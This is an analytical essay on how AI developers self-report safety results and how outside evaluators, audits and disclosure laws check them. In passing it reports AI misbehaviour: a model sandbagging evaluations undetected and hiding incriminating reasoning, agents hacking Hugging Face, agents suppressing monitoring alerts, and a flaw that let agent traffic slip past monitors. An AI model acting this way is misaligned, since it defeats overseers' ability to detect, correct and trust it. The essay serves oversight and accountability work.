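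Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. It grades companies on whether they answer its survey and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and neither makes a model safer by itself. The letter grades deserve less attention than the numerical scores, because a tiny difference in score can change the letter. The published scores fit a rule in which 2.3 earns a C+, so OpenAI missed that grade by 0.02, and its fall from C+ last winter may reflect a very small change in its score.

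Customers seem to put little pressure on developers to publish more, at least for models that anyone can download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2 per cent of the cards included safety-specific fields. They found practically no relation between a model's popularity and how much its card covered safety and similar matters. They measured coverage by counting keywords, so a vague warning could count as much as a test result.

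### Admissions against interest

Developers sometimes publish findings that look bad for them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Four weeks later it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level.

One explanation is that danger can help sell a model, but the finding also had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and began monitoring the model's use of tools for customers, which takes a lot of computing power.

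A less famous admission in the Astra card is harder to explain as advertising. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, better at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being caught. This finding gives customers no reason to pay more, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it. Its publication is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's researchers have a norm of publishing bad news, although the company sets it beside the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

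Fear of exposure may matter more when outsiders hold evidence. As Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. Those organisations had their own computer records and could have published the story first. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and OpenAI then traced that attack to its own agents. Anthropic may have feared the same embarrassment, or the attack may have prompted it to search its own records. Disclosure laws could also have influenced both companies.

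Readers can't tell from these admissions what share of bad results developers publish, because a company that publishes two embarrassing findings may have had only those two or many more.

### Late reports and later corrections

A safety report published after a model's release comes too late to help early users decide whether to use it. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising governments that it would be open about its models' capabilities and risks. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April and leaves the detailed technical report and further reports on dangerous capabilities for later.

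Readers may find it hard to tell afterwards that a model card was late. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list on its website, gives only the latest date for each card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, so readers can't tell from it that a card came out in April, after a delay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and the list dates its card 13 October. The card may have been late, or it may have been published on time and revised on that date.

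Supporting documents also come out late, though the delays are shorter. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the company was already correcting the card on 6 February but did not publish its separate sabotage risk report until 10 February.

Change logs also record mistakes that readers would otherwise miss. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.8 card to say that one test had allowed unlimited tokens instead of a million, which could matter a great deal to anyone comparing scores. Such corrections count in a developer's favour, but many buyers will already have read the original figures.

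Delays in reporting accidents can be more serious. In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. In the meantime, on 3 September, it released Astra, though the timing doesn't connect Astra with the incident. A company needs some time to establish what happened, but a government can't protect its systems or warn the people affected until it knows about the problem.

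### Metrics that developers define themselves

Published metrics are hardest for outsiders to check when a developer invents them and measures them on private data. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with its R&D Automation Index. The company announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

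The February figure provides a partial check on whether the rater is biased in Claude's favour. If the same rater applied the same standard in both months, it wrongly credited Claude with less than 1 per cent of the work in February, and errors of that size could not produce a rise to 26 per cent. The check fails if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if people and AI now share the work in ways that make it harder to tell who is leading.

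The unit of measurement may matter more. Suppose Claude leads 26 one-hour projects and people lead 74 ten-hour projects. Claude's share would be 26 per cent measured by projects but only 3.4 per cent measured by hours, and both figures would be accurate.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, but it suggests that "intern" may give readers too generous an idea of what the system does alone.

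The incentive to exaggerate is also unclear. A high figure attracts investors but may alarm regulators who worry about AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by letting outsiders rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the company's ratings. If the ratings agreed, that would show that the labels mean what the companies claim, though outsiders would still have to check that the sample was random.

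### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Developers have several plausible reasons to withhold details. A test question about weapons could help an attacker, elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, and published questions may end up in training data.

Developers keep more secret than these reasons justify. Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published margins of error for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. If one company can safely publish a detail, the risk of misuse is a poor reason for another to leave it out. For sensitive questions, a developer can publish one example with the pathogen's name removed. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, and publishing a single question adds little contamination.

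Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold details, particularly about elicitation, where a good method also improves the product. IBM's high transparency score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and a developer competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose. Reed and colleagues suggest that such a developer show its methods to an independent party, who can then state publicly whether they were sound. STREAM gives full credit for details withheld as sensitive if a third party vouches for them, so a developer can keep its secrets and still get a good rating.

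Developers don't describe the results that would have changed their minds, and their best excuse is uncertainty. Concerns about misuse and trade secrets don't explain the omission. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. A developer in that position can't honestly promise that a score of 70 per cent is safe and 71 per cent is dangerous. It could still publish a rough expectation before testing and explain any later change. This would take little work and give attackers nothing they could use.

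## Do outside evaluators and disclosure laws correct self-reporting?

In 2026 the leading developers began to show outside evaluators more of their methods and internal systems, and the evaluators have found faults that the developers missed. But most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the developer usually decides who gets access, to what, and for how long.

### Four jobs an outsider can take over

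| Job | What the outsider needs | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Knowledge of what the developer claims and how it uses the model | Which risks and models are within scope |
| Running the test | The model, time and computing power | The version, the dates and the budget |
| Checking the developer's own run | Records, code and the staff who did the work | Which records and which people |
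| Publishing the result | A right to publish without approval | Redactions, delays and whether to invite the evaluator back |

An outside evaluator who chooses the tests can examine things the developer would rather leave out. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended, with each team using its own methods. This is more useful than having the teams rerun tests the developer picked, but the developer still decides which kinds of risk they study.

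Outside evaluators don't need permission to test a product that is already on sale, so Epoch AI could report that the public o3 scored far below OpenAI's announced figure on FrontierMath. Models that anyone can download are even easier to test. Of the assessments listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models' weights.

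Before release, outside evaluators test whichever version the developer gives them. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and final launch candidates. Testers have more time with an early checkpoint, but it may differ from the released product. The final candidates are closer to that product but often arrive shortly before launch.

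Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even unlimited time with the final version of a model would not be enough for outside evaluators. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally long before they sell them. Some risks depend on how well a company monitors its models, and nobody can learn that by sending a model questions.

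Payment also gives a developer influence over an evaluator, but an evaluator that refuses payment may still depend on the developer for access. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It can't assess an unreleased model without that access, so a developer can punish an unwelcome report by not inviting METR again.

### The auditing proposal of January 2026

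Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed an audit closer to a financial one. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, because unreleased models and poor computer security can also cause harm.

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels:

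- *Level 1* is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models.
- *Level 2* requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
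- *Levels 3 and 4* take progressively less for granted. At the top level, an auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

The levels would help readers because "independently audited" can describe very different amounts of checking. A Level 1 audit is reasonable evidence that the tests the auditor saw are free of honest mistakes, but poor evidence that the company isn't hiding a bad result, since the auditor depends on the company for most of the facts.

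Passing an audit is itself a metric, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Suppose an auditor checks that staff close 95 per cent of safety alerts within a day. A company could comply by hiring more reviewers, but it could also tell reviewers to close alerts without reading them, or set the system to raise fewer alerts. The proposal's main defence is to let auditors define their own measures and change the audit's scope as problems emerge, so that a company can't prepare for a fixed list of checks.

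When auditors choose their own measures, two of them may reach different verdicts on the same company, and a company that fails can complain that nobody told it the standard. Brundage and colleagues also want a standardised process, which conflicts with giving auditors this freedom. A sensible compromise would fix the questions in advance and let the auditor choose the samples and tests.

The proposal also recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of these measures resemble the rules that made auditors more accurate in Gujarat, but the proposal only urges people to explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that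 assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work from it. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, although these authors also know best what developers have kept from them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment puts the evaluators in the developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) define the standard as the access that an employee doing similar risk assessments, or a senior alignment researcher, would have. They point to nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors already work on site.

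Outside evaluators had carried out two such assessments by September 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed his company to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them employee-like access too.

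The agreements that followed are quite different from one another:

| Evaluator and host | People and time | What they can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
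| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Redactions, and a special rule for what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many records | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

METR has the strongest terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, though METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently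 become more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, and wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. METR will study misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but publish some of what it learns. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work. He praises the choice of evaluators and the projects, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

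Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access it requests. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It hopes to make a fuller assessment in early 2027.

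This right to describe the limits matters because, as in Dye's model, outsiders can't otherwise tell a hidden bad result from a test that nobody ran. When a refusal is on the record, readers know that something exists and that the company would not show it, so they can treat the gap with the scepticism that Milgrom recommends. Apollo Research's arrangement goes further, as its terms for interviews show. Suppose an employee tells the team that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo may publish this if it can establish it independently, such as from the system's records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

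The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face was never released, so under the same terms the public might have learned nothing about that model from the evaluators. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but buyers and governments would have to trust the committee to act.

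A company can also restrict evaluators' access to its staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

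A company can also discourage staff from speaking openly to evaluators without a written rule. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But employees who think it might be true may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

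### What outside evaluation has found and changed

The best evidence for embedding evaluators comes from the three weeks a METR employee spent at Anthropic. The employee found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. In one, changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify traffic from the company's own agents, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing how Anthropic's systems fit together, so a tester with only remote access to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

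The public learned about this slowly. METR gave a 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff, so most METR employees did not see the full report. METR published more detail in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The approval step lets a developer withhold an awkward fact, but METR kept control of the conclusions it drew from the rest.

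Outside review has also changed a developer's own report. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 discussed the danger that its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the review anticipated. A reader who compared only the finished documents would not see how much of the improvement came from METR.

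Government testers have reported findings that are hard to get from a developer's headline figures. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised most tests as tests but rarely mentioned it. The institute depends on developers' cooperation for early access to models, since no British law obliges them to grant it.

Limited access constrained the investigation at OpenAI. The team at first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited it back twice, for six days in all. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the systems it had used. There was far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the agents' work was often "missing key details,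 wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.) The team did get fuller records after pointing out gaps in what OpenAI had first supplied, which a reader of a finished report could not have done.

These cases don't show how often outsiders would overturn a developer's conclusion, because METR and the developers chose where to look, and a pilot is most likely to go ahead when the developer hosting it expects a favorable result. The OpenAI pilots had produced no findings by the end of November 2026, because Transluce had not started and Apollo had been working for only about two weeks.

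### What the law requires

Laws can apply to developers who would never invite an evaluator. As of December 2026, they do much more to make developers publish information than to make anyone check it.

- *The EU's AI Act* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but need publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risk. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, for instance if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The European Commission can test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros,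 whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.
- *California's SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report with each new model. It doesn't prescribe particular tests. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but don't have to use any. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation.
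- *New York's RAISE Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is broadly similar. It requires a published framework and a report of any serious safety incident within 72 hours. The state can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, including for false statements.
- *Illinois's SB 315* requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the act.
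- *The White House accord* of September 2026 is a voluntary promise by six technology companies to improve their internal controls and to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

California's other two measures of 2026 concern outside evaluators. SB 813 grew out of a proposal for the state to recognise private bodies that would verify developers' safety, with participation voluntary for developers. AB 1405 grew out of a proposal to have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Neither proposal required developers to run tests, publish results or admit an auditor, but both could help buyers tell competent auditors from unqualified ones.

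Illinois goes furthest of the American states on independent checking, but the wording of its act limits how much an audit will show. The auditor checks compliance with the act, much of which concerns whether the developer has a framework and describes certain things in it, so a developer could pass by following an undemanding framework. The developer also hires the auditor, an arrangement that in Gujarat produced many readings that favored the companies being audited. Illinois could reduce this problem before 2028 by having someone else repeat a random share of the audits.

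The accord has had some effect despite being voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Altman had made his promise more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord may have influenced the programme's timing or description more than its existence.

### Is a million-dollar penalty enough?

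Misreporting pays when the gain is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Take SB 53's maximum of 1 million dollars, and assume the following:

1. A developer makes one false statement about its safety tests, and this brings in 50 million dollars of extra profit by letting it launch earlier.
2. The state has a 10 per cent chance of detecting and proving the falsehood.
3. The court imposes the maximum penalty, and the developer suffers no other loss.
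4. The developer decides by calculation alone.

If a developer gains 50 million dollars by misreporting and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined 1 million dollars, the expected penalty is 100,000 dollars, a five-hundredth of the gain. Even if detection were certain, the developer would still be 49 million dollars ahead. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to reach 500 million dollars to remove the expected profit.

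European fines can reach that size. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion dollars could be fined up to 3 per cent of it, or 600 million. A 10 per cent chance of paying that fine costs 60 million on average, which is more than the gain, provided that the Commission would impose the maximum.

The third assumption is the least realistic, because a company caught lying about safety may also lose customers, and a court may order it to change how it works, which could cost far more than the fine. Outside evaluators also reduce the penalty needed to deter lying, because they raise the chance of detection. If embedded evaluators raised that chance from 10 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed would fall from $500 million to $100 million. That is still a hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation, so the law relies heavily on reputation, on repeated violations or on developers that don't want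 to lie.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he considers the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

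Neither report mentions SB 53, although the state's own AI disclosure law had been in force for more than ten months. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state seeks $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. It will be small if each misleading statement counts once, but will reach the $500 million in the example if each of 200,000 customers who relied on a statement counts separately.

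Taking away the profits also works well as a deterrent only when detection is likely. In the same example, a developer with a 10 per cent chance of losing its 50 million dollars still expects to keep 45 million.

The suit may also affect what developers admit. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to write such things down. A duty to publish helps counter this by making silence risky too. Courts and regulators could also punish concealed problems severely and be more lenient about those a company reports promptly.

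### Objections to outside evaluation

Some critics think the evaluators are too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

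Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which answer part of the complaint by letting METR publish without a veto. METR has also published conclusions at odds with Anthropic's, such as its estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Friendship with Anthropic has evidently not kept METR silent, though nobody can know what a more distant evaluator would have added. The point about authority is still valid, because a bank examiner is backed by law, whereas METR can complain publicly if Anthropic ends the arrangement but can't insist on staying.

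Commercial ties seem a greater worry than social ones. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an evaluator that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

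Any audit that repeats every year can become box-ticking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This kind of audit is harder to satisfy with paperwork than a list of required documents, because evaluators have to look for evidence that the claims are false. But the developer still writes the claims, and a cautious developer will write modest ones, so evaluators also need the freedom to pursue problems that no claim mentions.

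Developers worry about secrets and lawsuits. An evaluator working on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment, and may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-owned devices, logged access and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival. They point out that on-site work can be more secure than remote testing, which sends valuable credentials over the internet. Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them bear this risk, which is a good argument for making them compulsory.

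Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months, redacting only sensitive information and noting wherever a redaction affects the conclusions. The burden on the developer is mostly the staff time needed to arrange access and answer questions. They expect the benefits to be substantially greater, and OpenAI's experience gives them some support, since it reported great cost and delay to its research after the Hugging Face attack. Preventing one such incident would justify many visits, though it is uncertain whether evaluators would have prevented this one.

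Outside evaluation is limited more by a shortage of expertise than of money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. If six evaluators each read 50 randomly chosen records of agents' work a day for 20 days, they would read 6,000 in all. If one record in 10,000 shows serious misbehaviour, they would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one such record. With 30 evaluators, the chance would be 95 per cent.

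Evaluators rarely choose what to check at random, and a small team can do better by looking where monitoring is weakest, as METR's lone tester did in March. Software can also search millions of records for them, although investigators at OpenAI found that AI agents' judgement was much worse than their own. New embedded work takes people away from the tests that the same organisations run before each release. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to attract more evaluators over time, but developers already employ many of the people best qualified for this work.
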